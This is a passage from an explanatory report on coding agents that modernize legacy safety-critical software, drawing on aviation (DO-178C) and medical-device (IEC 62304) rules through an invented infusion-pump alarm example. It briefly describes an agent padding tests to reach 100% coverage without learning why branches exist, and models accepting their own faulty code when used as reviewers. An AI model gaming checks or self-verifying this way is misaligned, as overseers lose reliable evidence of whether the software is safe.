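The agents assigned these labels themselves, and no outside expert audited them, so the index does not measure accuracy, as Macedo and Costa acknowledge. The project also recorded ten broader gaps. People settled five, including all three critical ones, with documented decisions and put two out of scope, while three minor or moderate gaps remained. The agents wrote 53 scenarios for comparing the old and new programs, but the comparison was unfinished when the paper appeared. Reversa therefore offers a sensible format for a recovered specification but almost no evidence yet about whether having one helps.

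Ahmed and Galib have more measurements. In AgentModernize, one agent extracts business rules from the old code and another arranges them in what they call a behavioural specification graph:

G = (V, E, Pre, Post, Inv)

V is a set of operations, such as "validate order". The links in E show the order of operations and whether each link is sequential, conditional, parallel or followed after an error. Pre and Post give the conditions that must hold before and after each operation, and Inv gives those that must hold throughout. In one example, the graph records that a suspended account cannot place orders, except an order to disconnect. That exception was only implicit in the COBOL program's control flow. A third agent writes the new program from the graph. A fourth tests it and sends failures back for correction, up to three times.

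They wrote eight scenarios, seven from telecoms and one from banking, each with at most 310 lines of old code. The scenarios contained 106 rules, 42 of them implicit. The score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed, averaged over the scenarios and three trials. For comparison, they gave the same model all the old material in a single prompt and asked for a modern version.

| Model | Four agents with feedback | Single prompt |
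|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 7.8% | 16.0% |

These figures come from the revised paper, which finds that the single prompt beats the four agents with the two stronger models. As Fawcett points out, the May 2026 version had the four agents ahead with every model and the single prompt at 0.0% throughout. Between the versions, Ahmed and Galib changed how they generated the tests, so that a program no longer failed because it used a different name for an endpoint, the address at which other software calls it. That probably explains why the single prompt stopped scoring zero.

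Fawcett raises a good objection to the more lenient tests. A rebuilt program often has existing callers that will use the old name. The revised scores are fairer when the program can be redesigned freely, but a changed name is a failure when the replacement must work in a running system.

The correction loop also had mixed results. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the contract renewal scenario from 0% to 53.3% but lowered the billing dispute scenario from 75.8% to 12.1%, because fixing two rules there broke seven others. On average, the loop made no difference.

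Ahmed and Galib report that the graphs contained 92.3% of the expected rules, and they conclude that the weak point was writing the code, not understanding the old system. The scores support the claim that writing the code was a weak point. It is less certain that the old system was well understood, because one person wrote the scenarios and compiled the expected rules from a list that GPT-4o had drafted from the same old code. Rules that language models tend to overlook could be missing from both the graphs and the expected rules. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution. When MITRE had models extract logic from federal legacy code, the automatic quality measures did not match human experts' judgement, and MITRE recommended close supervision for mission-critical systems.

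### A specification that inherits the fault

Suppose an agent recovers a specification from the pump's old alarm module and writes, "The alarm starts 30 seconds after a blockage." In Reversa's terms, that claim is confirmed because the code does this. A second agent derives a test from the sentence, a third writes the new module, and the test passes. The specification, test and code now agree, but the alarm still starts 20 seconds too late.

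The agreement shows only consistency, because the number in all three came from the same place. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) makes this point about formal verification, in which a program proves that code meets a specification. A specification inferred from faulty code alone will encode the fault, so the code will pass verification when it should fail against a specification that is faithful to the requirement.

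Ahmed and Galib say their design avoids circularity because its tests come from the graph rather than directly from the old code. The design does avoid testing the new program against itself, but the graph comes from the old code, so a fault that the first agent describes accurately will pass through every later stage.

Only information from outside the code can break this circle, such as the original source of the rules, if it still exists. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for legislation and uses it to write a program for French family benefits from the text of the law. The program's results matched those of the official simulator in every case the researchers could compare. The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so they read its source code and found a discrepancy that comparing outputs had missed. Documentation can serve the same purpose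 on a smaller scale. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) derived formal conditions from the natural-language descriptions already in programs and found previously unknown bugs where the code violated them.

A hazard analysis starts from the harm. For the pump, clinicians and engineers would ask how long a patient can safely go without the drug and how quickly pressure builds behind a blockage. They could work out a limit without looking at the old function, so it would be an independent check on the 30 in that function.

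Domain experts can do this too, if someone asks them the right question. An expert who agrees that the specification describes the old pump correctly may still say no when asked whether a blocked line should go 30 seconds without an alarm. People's memories also differ. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), based on work inside a modernization project, recommends one interview about how the system works now and another about what people want from the new one. It also advises checking opinions against logs, reports and other evidence from the system.

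Records of what actually happened are a stronger check on code than another program is, but teams seldom use them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to turn laws into code and finds that most checked their code against the administration's own code or tests, or against another calculator. For a pump, the closest equivalent to such records would be incident reports and alarm logs from devices in use.

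### How the US tax agency sorted its mismatches

The US Internal Revenue Service had to settle such disagreements on a very large scale when it rewrote two programs at the core of its individual tax system, moving them from assembly language to Java. The project began in 2016, so its methods were not designed for coding agents. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), explains how the project worked.

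The new programs' outputs had to match those of the old ones. In effect, the agency had made the old behaviour the specification. It ran both versions on large volumes of data and sorted every mismatch into one of three classes:

- An error in the new Java code, which the team had to fix.
- A problem in the old system's logic or data. Some of these were only inconsistencies of format that prevented a match and did no harm in production.
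- An "Acceptable Difference", which the team would leave alone after testing that it harmed no other system. Any sign of harm disqualified it.

The classes matter because a mismatch did not automatically count against the new code, even though the old system was the reference. An agent told only to "make the outputs match" would have reproduced the old system's errors too. But the comparison could reveal only differences between the two programs, so if both misapplied a tax rule in the same way, there was no mismatch to classify.

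Matching was slow. The agency had planned to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before running the systems side by side in April 2024. When it became clear that the project would miss this target, the chief information officer approved starting the side-by-side run anyway and fixing defects during it. Government Executive (2024) reported that by October 2024 the agency had postponed the switch planned for January 2025.

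### Precedence by kind of fact

Whether the specification or the old code should be the authority depends on what kind of fact is in dispute. Always favoring one over the other gives bad answers for part of any real system.

| Kind of fact | What prevails | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | The approved specification, until the board changes it | The alarm sounds within 10 seconds |
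| Interface that others rely on | What the old code actually does, until the owners of the calling software agree to a change | The format and number of alarm messages sent to the monitoring station |
| Coding convention | The surrounding code, unless the team has recorded a newer decision | How the module writes to its log |
| Build detail | Whatever works when the agent runs it | The folder that holds the tests |

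The last two rows follow from the experiments on outdated instruction files. The interface row protects people who relied on the software's actual behavior without ever seeing the specification. Nobody appears to have tested the whole rule on agents, so only arguments support its value for them so far.

When no requirement covers a behaviour, the agent should keep it for now, as with the old pump's repeat alarm, and list it as an open question. The old code is the authority until somebody settles that question. When a whole system has no specification, as with much old COBOL, nearly all of its behaviour starts out as an open question.

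The difficult step is deciding which row a fact belongs in. The logic that restarts the pump's timer after a pressure dip can delay the alarm past 10 seconds, so it falls under required behaviour even though it looks like an internal coding detail, and the agent has to change it if it breaks the limit. A compiler version is normally a build detail, but it becomes a requirement if the pump maker validated its software with that version. The agent then can't substitute a newer compiler, even one that works. When a fact fits two rows, the agent should apply the higher one and report the choice.

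The 30-second wait could fit two rows. Suppose the monitoring station ignores any alarm in the first 15 seconds of a blockage, because its makers knew that the old pump never sent one so early. The wait is then part of an interface as well as a violation of ALM-7. Required behaviour ranks higher, so the agent builds the new module to 10 seconds. But if the company releases the pump without changing the station, the alarm will sound at the bedside and may never appear at the nurses' station. The company therefore has to get the station changed first, which it can do only if the agent or somebody else has found out that the station depends on the delay.

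## How do avionics rules keep code tied to its requirements?

Aviation regulators expect companies to find this kind of inherited behaviour before an aircraft flies. The rules are in DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. Pothon (2012) writes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee revising the previous edition, DO-178B from 1992, wanted to clear up errors and gaps "without raising the bar". Much of the guidance written for the old edition therefore still explains the new one.

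The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. The European regulator, EASA, does the same in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). The standard has no legal force of its own, and a company may propose another way to show compliance.

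DO-178C consists mostly of objectives and the evidence required for each. It states what a company must achieve but not how, as Umer (2025) points out in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*. The company in that study wrote its most critical software in short cycles, much as web developers do, and still met the objectives. This approach doesn't exclude coding agents, provided the company can produce the evidence.

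### Five levels

Before anyone writes the software, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, and the level sets how much evidence the company needs. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the developer checks the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must reach in the code |
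|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | Nothing specified |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing specified |

The computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces is typically Level A. According to the FAA, source code isn't part of the approved design data at Level D. Old behaviour is therefore more likely to remain there unnoticed. Medical software has its own standard, IEC 62304, but the pump alarm illustrates the aviation rules just as well.

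### From requirement to code and back

DO-178C has two layers of software requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements state how its components will do it, in enough detail that a programmer can write the code without further information. ALM-7, with its 10-second limit, would be a high-level requirement. The low-level requirements under it might require the software to read the pressure every second, start a timer when the reading passes a threshold, and sound the alarm when the timer reaches eight seconds.

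Trace links connect each requirement to the layers above and below it, down to the code and tests. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum on DO-178B, explains why the links must work in both directions. Tracing down from a requirement shows whether anyone implemented it, while tracing up from the code shows where each piece came from and whether the program contains anything that no requirement accounts for. An agent that copied the old module's repeat alarm would produce code with no link to a requirement.

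The repeat alarm is easier to miss when the links are coarse. If the team links the whole alarm module to ALM-7, the repeat alarm sits inside a module that already has a valid link. Linking every line would expose it, but EASA warns that links that fine can become unwieldy to maintain. Companies also tend to leave tracing until late. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) describes it as mostly manual work done at the end, which the paper's tools try to spread over each change. Someone reconstructing a link at the end of a project may just pick the requirement that fits best.

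### Requirements that the software team adds

Some legitimate behaviour isn't specified by any higher-level requirement. For example, ALM-7 leaves open how often to read the pressure, so the programmer has to choose. DO-178C calls a requirement that adds such behaviour a derived requirement. The team must write it down with a reason and send it back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because they may know of a danger that the programmer doesn't.

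Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) worked through a Level B example in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*. Their software steers a drone away from other aircraft, using functions taken from a NASA project. They wrote the requirements in Alloy, a formal language whose analyser searches for cases that break a stated rule. The analyser found a case in which the drone recognised a collision threat but did nothing about it. One requirement didn't specify when to start an avoiding manoeuvre, and another didn't specify which of several threats to avoid first.

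The team tightened both requirements and added two derived ones, each with a rationale. A second search found no such case, but it covered only scenarios with at most five objects of each kind. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then checked all 16 against a list of questions, including whether each derived requirement was justified. The researchers did not complete the later software integration phase, so the example provides more evidence about requirements than about the finished program.

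On the pump, this rule applies to the logic that restarts the timer whenever the pressure dips, which no requirement mentions. If the agent keeps that logic, under DO-178C the team would record it as a derived requirement and show it to the safety engineers, who would probably recognise the danger to patients. But the rule only works if somebody declares the behaviour. Before an agent writes any code, the team can ask it to list the behaviours it plans to copy. These are in effect candidate derived requirements, and the rule fails for any that the agent leaves off the list.

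### Finding the code that no requirement explains

Structural coverage analysis can find undeclared behaviour without relying on anyone to remember or disclose it. It starts from requirements-based tests, whose expected results come from the requirements, not the code. DO-178C calls for tests with normal inputs and with abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading far out of range. It also requires a check that the test procedures are correct.

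1. The team runs the requirements-based tests while a tool records which parts of the code run.
2. The tool lists the parts that never ran.
3. For each part, somebody finds out why no test reached it.
4. The team fixes the cause and runs the tests again.

The third step has five possible answers.

| Why the code never ran | Invented example on the pump | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A test is missing | A requirement covers blockages on battery power, but every test used mains power | Write the test from the requirement |
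| A requirement is missing | The alarm repeats two minutes after a nurse mutes it, and nurses rely on this | Write the requirement, have it reviewed, then test it |
| The code is extraneous | The module sends each reading to a printer that the new pump doesn't have | Remove it |
| The code is dead, so it can never run | A branch handles readings above 500, but an earlier line caps them at 400 | Remove it |
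| The code is deliberately deactivated | A routine for a two-channel model of the same pump is switched off | Show that it can't switch itself on by accident, and test it for the model that uses it |

In DO-178C's terms, extraneous code is any code that traces to no requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that can't run and was left behind by a development mistake, whereas deactivated code is there on purpose, and somebody can point to the reason. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that extraneous code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. This gives a coding agent a reason not to copy a working routine from an old module, as it could freely do in an ordinary project, because someone has to explain every part of the routine.

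The order of the steps matters. If a team tells an agent to "raise coverage to 100%", the obvious approach is to open each untested branch, find an input that reaches it, and record whatever the code returns as the expected result. Coverage reaches 100%, but the team doesn't learn why those branches exist, and the new tests hide the useful finding that they were untested. EASA calls this approach structural testing and says it can't replace structural coverage analysis.

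### What each kind of coverage can expose

The three degrees of coverage in the table of levels catch different leftovers. Suppose the new pump sounds its alarm under this rule, which an agent has partly copied from the old module:

alarm = blocked AND (ten seconds have passed OR service mode)

The last condition comes from the old pump, where technicians used a service mode that set off the alarm immediately. The new requirements don't mention it. These tests show what it takes to find it:

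| Test | Blocked | Ten seconds passed | Service mode | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

A tester working from ALM-7 would write the first three. Test 1 alone may be enough to run every statement, which satisfies Level C. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes of the decision, which satisfies Level B. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the blockage, and tests 1 and 3 for the ten seconds. Nothing does it for the service mode until someone adds test 4, and no requirement gives a reason to write that test. The gap in coverage leads the team to the leftover condition. (For a decision with n separate conditions, this usually takes n + 1 tests,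 compared with 2ⁿ for every combination.)

Level A coverage can still miss untested behavior because it records which outcomes occurred but not in what order. If the old module restarts its timer in a separate branch that runs only during a dip, a test with a steady blockage will leave that branch unexecuted, and the coverage analysis will reveal it. But a programmer might write the same logic as a single rule, "if the pressure is high, add a second to the timer, otherwise set it to zero". A test that starts with a clear line and then blocks it runs both halves of the rule, so coverage is complete even though no test has included a dip during a blockage.

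Coverage also can't show that a value is wrong. The old 30-second wait runs in every test of a blocked line, so it would never appear on the list of unexecuted code. The requirements-based test has to catch the error by expecting a 10-second wait.

Levels A to C also call for a check on how components affect one another. EASA gives the example of a component that uses a value another component calculates, perhaps at a different rate. If the pump's sensor module refreshes the pressure only every five seconds, an alarm module that waits 10 seconds after the first high reading may sound up to 15 seconds after the pressure rises, even though each module could pass its own tests. An agent that ports one module and tests it with simulated readings would miss this, so the tests for this objective should normally run on the complete program.

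### Reusing software that already flew

In the circular, "legacy software" means software that the regulator approved under an earlier edition of the standard, not all existing code. Under the FAA's rules, a company that wants to reuse legacy software starts by reviewing its service history. The company must plan how to resolve any safety-related faults or open problem reports that could matter in the new aircraft.

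The old evidence must also be strong enough for the new use. The safety assessment of the new installation sets the required level, and a table matches levels from earlier editions to current ones. Software that met Level 2 of the 1985 edition is acceptable where the new aircraft needs Level B, C or D. If the aircraft needs Level A, the company has to bring the evidence up to the current standard.

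If the company wants to change the software, it must also analyse the impact to establish how far the change reaches and what to verify again. Trace links make this much easier because they show which tests and components depend on an altered requirement. If there is no change and the earlier checks succeed, the original approval can stand.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the best-known example of what engineers can miss in such a reuse. Rockets don't fall under DO-178, but the inquiry board's report describes a failure that any reuse rule has to deal with. The rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its position and movement, ran software from Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight because on earlier Arianes this had allowed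 a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The software tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large, and nothing in the program handled the error. The backup and active units ran the same software, and both shut down. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up.

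The inquiry board found that the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification. The software had therefore met its requirements. The board also found that the team had kept the alignment function for commonality, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. A coding agent that preserves old behaviour by default follows the same reasoning.

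Some of DO-178C's checks might have helped. Tracing the alignment function back to its requirements would have shown that Ariane 5 didn't need it after lift-off, and the team could have switched it off. But if the team had copied the old requirements along with the old code, the link would have been intact. Coverage analysis wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the conversion ran normally in every test with Ariane 4's speeds. A test with Ariane 5's real flight path would have exposed it, and simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. This suggests giving an agent that ports old code the new product's operating conditions as well as its requirements, and asking which limits the old code depends on.

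### Requirements written from finished code

Companies sometimes have working software but no requirements for it, such as a library that was never meant for aircraft. DO-178C permits them to write the requirements from the code, which it calls reverse engineering. The definition Rierson quotes in *Reverse Engineering* covers data that never existed, can't be found or is inadequate.

When several companies proposed to do this, an international group of regulators, the Certification Authorities Software Team, set out its concerns in a position paper, CAST-18. The paper was not binding. FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* describes the group's papers as neither policy nor guidance. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the agency has removed links to its old papers.

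In *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, a study for the FAA, Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016) explain the main problem with writing requirements from existing code. Programmers normally start from a requirement that others have already checked, so if the code disagrees with it, they change the code. When they write a requirement from existing code, nobody yet knows whether that code is correct, so the requirement can inherit its faults.

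Their answer is to bring in a subject matter expert who knows what the finished system has to do. The expert compares the recovered requirements with that knowledge and files a problem report for each difference. The people writing the requirements should also report gaps as they go. For example, if a function uses a memory address without first checking that it is valid, they should report the missing check rather than write a requirement that leaves it out.

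Romanski and colleagues would also forbid requirements that merely restate the code, because anyone can produce them without understanding its purpose. EASA makes the same objection to low-level requirements in pseudo-code, which is program-like text in loose English. If the requirement is "when a reading falls below the limit, set the timer to zero", the code matches it almost word for word. A tester then writes a test for that sentence, the test runs the branch, and coverage reaches 100%. The analysis that should have exposed the restart logic now certifies it. (The 2013 version of the memorandum, EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), dropped this section because a companion document to DO-178C had taken up the subject.)

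Coding agents can turn any function into fluent requirements in seconds, which creates a real danger that the requirements will merely restate the code. For a pump's software, a useful test is whether a requirement would still make sense if the program were completely different. "Sound the alarm within 10 seconds, even if the pressure fluctuates" passes this test, but "Set the timer to zero" fails because it describes a step in one particular program.

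It is uncertain how well the practice works with human engineers. Romanski and colleagues invited more than 3,500 people in the industry to take a survey and received 162 replies about software. Of those who approve software, 18% said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering, while developers reported that regulators had initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects. With so few replies, neither figure is reliable. The two case studies examined projects that had already gained approval. Verocel, the company that had carried out those projects, employed two of the three researchers. The case studies show that the framework matches accepted practice, but they don't measure how many errors it catches.

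Romanski and colleagues don't count it as reverse engineering if people write requirements after the code exists but can't see the code. If nobody can establish whether the writers used the code, a reviewer should assume that they did. Their access is easier to check when the writer is a coding agent, because its log lists every file it opened, whereas a human programmer may remember the old module without leaving any record. A team could therefore have one agent write low-level requirements from ALM-7 in a workspace without the old module, and use the log as evidence that the agent didn't open it. The log doesn't cover what the model learned in training, which matters if the old code is public.

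### When the requirement itself is wrong

All of these checks compare software with its requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when the requirements are unsafe. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow had sent false readings to MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

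The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Investigators found that the software had behaved as designed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unintended activation, and had rated its effect in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. A requirement to act on one sensor can be linked correctly to the code, and tests based on it will pass.

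The MCAS error was in the safety assessment and the system design, and DO-178C starts from the results of both. Sending derived requirements back to the safety engineers doesn't help when they have already accepted the dangerous assumption. Boeing's correction changed the requirement so that MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree.

If the board that approved ALM-7 had written 60 seconds, an agent following every aviation rule would build a pump that waits a minute. The agent could still help by noting that 60 seconds seemed long for a blocked line, but DO-178C doesn't assign anyone to consider such comments from a tool, so the team would have to arrange that itself.

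### Whether a coding agent needs qualification

Companies use many tools to build aircraft software, and a faulty tool may insert an error into the code or fail to find an existing one. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular job. DO-330, a separate document published with DO-178C, contains the rules for it. According to Pothon, the committee made DO-330 independent of aviation so that other fields, including medical devices, could use it.

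A tool needs qualification only if the company uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity and doesn't check its output. How rigorous the qualification must be depends on the damage the tool could do. In the FAA's correspondence table, a tool that produces code for Level A software needs the highest of five qualification levels, and one that produces code for Level D needs the fourth-highest. Tools that only check software need the fourth-highest or the lowest.

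EASA gives a company no credit for using an unqualified program to generate source code from a design. People must review, analyse and test the generated code in full, as if a programmer had written it. A coding agent fits this category. A company could already let an unqualified agent write airborne code, but this would save only the work of writing it. The company would still need to do every review, trace link, test and coverage analysis.

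The main temptation is to let an agent do the checking as well. If an agent reviews the code against ALM-7 and the company drops its human review as a result, the agent has become a verification tool and needs qualification. Having a second copy of the same model review the first copy's work doesn't obviously provide independence. DO-178C defines independence as verification by someone other than the developer, although it allows tools to do an equivalent job. Cuadron and Gupta found that several models accepted their own wrong code more readily than other models' wrong code, which is a good reason to be strict about independence.

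Qualifying a language model would be difficult. EASA expects a code generator to be tested on a representative set of input files, with limits on how complex the designs may be. Such a generator accepts a small formal language, while a coding agent accepts any text in any repository. The experiments on outdated instruction files also show how much one stray sentence can change an agent's output, so it is hard to see what a representative set of inputs would contain.

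Changes to the tool are a further problem. Zietsman describes three cases under DO-330:

- If the tool, its settings and its surroundings all stay the same, the qualification remains valid.
- If only the surroundings change, the company must show that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool itself changes, the company must analyse the effects and requalify what they touch.

Model providers release new versions every few months, and the software around the model changes even more often. A company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers and never updating it, but that wouldn't solve the problem of unlimited inputs.

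Qualifying small conventional tools and applying them to whatever the agent produces is more practical. A coverage analyser does a narrow, repeatable job, so qualifying one is routine. The agent can then propose code, tests and trace links, and its reliability matters less because the evidence comes from the qualified tools. People still have to judge each gap the analyser finds, and there will be more gaps if the agent produces code faster.

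### New aviation rules for AI

Regulators and standards bodies are also writing rules for AI that becomes part of an aviation system. Zietsman reviews two, EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 on trustworthy AI and EUROCAE's planned standard ED-324, which had a target date of December 2026. DO-178C is hard to apply to this kind of AI because a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and nobody can trace it line by line to a requirement.

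That difficulty doesn't carry over to a model that only writes source code, because the aircraft runs an ordinary program that people can read, trace and test. The model may produce different programs from the same prompt, but the company certifies one of them. Until a regulator issues specific rules for generative AI as a programming tool, the general rules on unqualified tools are the natural ones to apply.

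Zietsman found no aviation standard or guidance that specifies what an agent's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, must contain. He proposes that such a file should state how people can verify its claims and when it stops being valid, by analogy with the events that end a tool's qualification. His paper promotes his own framework, and he uses that framework to judge that 37% of such documents fall short. An expiry condition is still a sensible idea. At Supabase, a line reading "valid until the dashboard leaves React 18" would have shown the agent that the rule expired on the day the team moved to version 19.

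## How do medical device rules handle changes and legacy software?

The infusion pump would fall under IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The IEC published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Like DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, it requires activities and records but leaves the programming method to the company. It doesn't cover validation of the finished device, so a company could follow every clause and still have the wrong number in ALM-7, although it would have a fair chance of noticing the error during the required risk analysis.

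### Three safety classes

The manufacturer puts its software in Class A, B or C according to the worst harm the software could contribute to. It must assume that the software will fail because, according to IEC's amendment, *Medical device software* (2015), there is no agreed way to estimate how likely failure is. When choosing the class, it may take into account protection outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off.

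| Class | Worst outcome, after outside protection | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Write and verify requirements, test the whole system against them, control changes, resolve problems |
| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that isn't serious | All of the above, plus an architecture, risk controls among the requirements, checks on each unit and on how units work together |
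| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design for each unit and interface, any separation between parts that safety depends on, and stricter checks on units |

Before the amendment, system testing was required only for Classes B and C. In every class, manufacturers must verify the requirements, which includes checking that they don't contradict one another and can be tested.

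The pump's alarm module is in Class C if a blocked line could seriously harm a patient and only the software would detect the blockage. An independent pressure switch with its own buzzer might lower the class. The lower class would then depend on the switch, and an agent porting the module to a pump without one could not learn this from the code.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how, between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people, some of whom died.

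AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which physically block an unsafe action whatever the software does. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the company chose to rely on the computer in the Therac-25 rather than duplicate all of these interlocks. Its programmers started from the Therac-6 software and also used some Therac-20 routines. The quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines, and their reuse was discovered only after a bug related to one of the accidents was also found in the Therac-20.

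The Therac-20 contained the same error that contributed to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences. Its service record was therefore poor evidence about the safety of the software alone. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software, and that a complete rewrite may often be safer than reuse. They also warn against blaming only the coding error, since fixing each flaw as it appeared had not made the Therac-25 safe.

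They recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody later undoes them by accident. For a coding agent, such a record would have to list the hardware the old code relied on. A team should also check that its hardware protection is independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

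### From a hazard to a tested control

For Classes B and C, the manufacturer has to record a chain of links from each hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to a possible source of harm, to the evidence that it has dealt with the danger. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, name delayed detection of a blockage as one of the dangers that a safety analysis of an infusion pump must consider. For the invented pump, the chain might look like this:

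| Link | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | The line is blocked, the patient is getting no drug, and no nurse knows |
| Part of the software | The alarm module |
| Specific cause | The timer restarts whenever the pressure dips |
| Risk control | The alarm must sound within 10 seconds, even if the pressure fluctuates |
| Verification | A test with a fluctuating blockage, with its expected result, outcome, date and software version |

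This chain starts from harm to a patient, whereas the avionics links start from a requirement, so it can expose a mistake in ALM-7 itself. If clinicians say that a newborn can safely go only 5 seconds without the drug, the 10-second control is inadequate, even if the code implements it perfectly. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) therefore asks the company to verify both that it has implemented the control and that the control reduces the risk.

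The company must also consider whether a control creates a new danger. For example, a shorter wait may cause more false alarms. If somebody had raised the old pump's wait to 30 seconds to avoid them, an agent should find the explanation in the chain.

Keeping the links up to date takes a lot of effort because the manufacturer has to work out which safety records are affected whenever a requirement or the software changes. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that language models draft and update these records, with a source for each entry, and that an expert accept or reject each entry. They outline how to evaluate this proposal but report no trial of it.

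### Problems, changes and borrowed components

An agent that finds a 30-second wait where the approved requirement is 10 seconds has found a problem in software that hospitals may already be using. IEC's *Medical device software* (IEC 62304, 2006) requires the manufacturer to write a problem report for each problem it detects, before or after release, and to state how critical it is. It then lists the next steps: the manufacturer investigates, informs those affected, makes any correction through change control, keeps records, looks for trends across reports and verifies the result. So even if the agent uses the 10-second wait in the new pump's software, it should still report the 30-second wait in the old pump's.

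Change control begins with a change request. The manufacturer analyses how the change would affect the released software and the systems connected to it, which would include the monitoring station that ignores early alarms. It then identifies which development activities it has to repeat, such as design or testing, and completes them before release. Its records must link the request, the problem report behind it and the approval, so a commit message reading "fix alarm timeout" would not be enough.

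Software of unknown provenance, or SOUP, is a component that wasn't developed for a medical device or that lacks adequate development records. Kaestner's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* lists operating systems, databases, libraries and even a snippet of source code from another project in the same organisation as examples. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must state what it needs each SOUP component to do. A manufacturer can't declare a device's whole software system to be SOUP.

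Code that an agent writes for the pump isn't automatically SOUP, because the company developed it for that device and can keep records of its development. Its status is less clear if the agent reproduces a public library function from memory or copies a routine from an old project whose records are missing. This is an interpretation, since the definition doesn't mention AI, but it gives a team a reason to ask its agents where they got each borrowed routine.

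### The route for legacy software

IEC defines legacy software more narrowly than everyday usage does, as medical device software that went on the market legally and is still on sale, but for which the company lacks enough evidence of development under the current standard. The 2015 amendment added Clause 4.4, which lets the manufacturer show compliance for such software without redoing its whole development. The clause was mainly meant to help companies that needed to show compliance with the standard under European law.

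Suppose the old pump has been on sale since 2004. The company would take four steps:

1. **Review experience and risk.** It assesses reports of incidents and near misses, from users and from its own staff. It then examines how the software fits into the device, whether the risk controls in the software still work, and which hazardous situations could arise from continued use. For each way in which the software could contribute, it defines a control.
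2. **Find the gaps.** It compares its records with those the standard requires for requirements, architecture, system testing and risk management, given the safety class. It checks that the old records are still valid. For each missing record, it estimates how much producing it would reduce risk, and decides on that basis whether to create it. Records of system tests are the minimum.
3. **Close the gaps.** It makes a plan and carries it out. It may use existing objective evidence to write a missing record, without repeating the original activity. Any problems it finds go through the problem resolution process.
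4. **Record a rationale.** It documents the exact version and why continued use is justified.

Considering risk together with field reports matters because the 30-second wait may never show up in complaints. The risk analysis covers what happens when an alarm is late, whether or not anyone has complained.

Even for Class C software, the route's gap analysis leaves out detailed design, unit checks and integration tests. This is a reasonable compromise, since writing a design document for twenty-year-old code doesn't by itself make a patient safer. But the route leaves the company to judge which gaps matter, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to decide that few do.

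### Keeping old code without making it the specification

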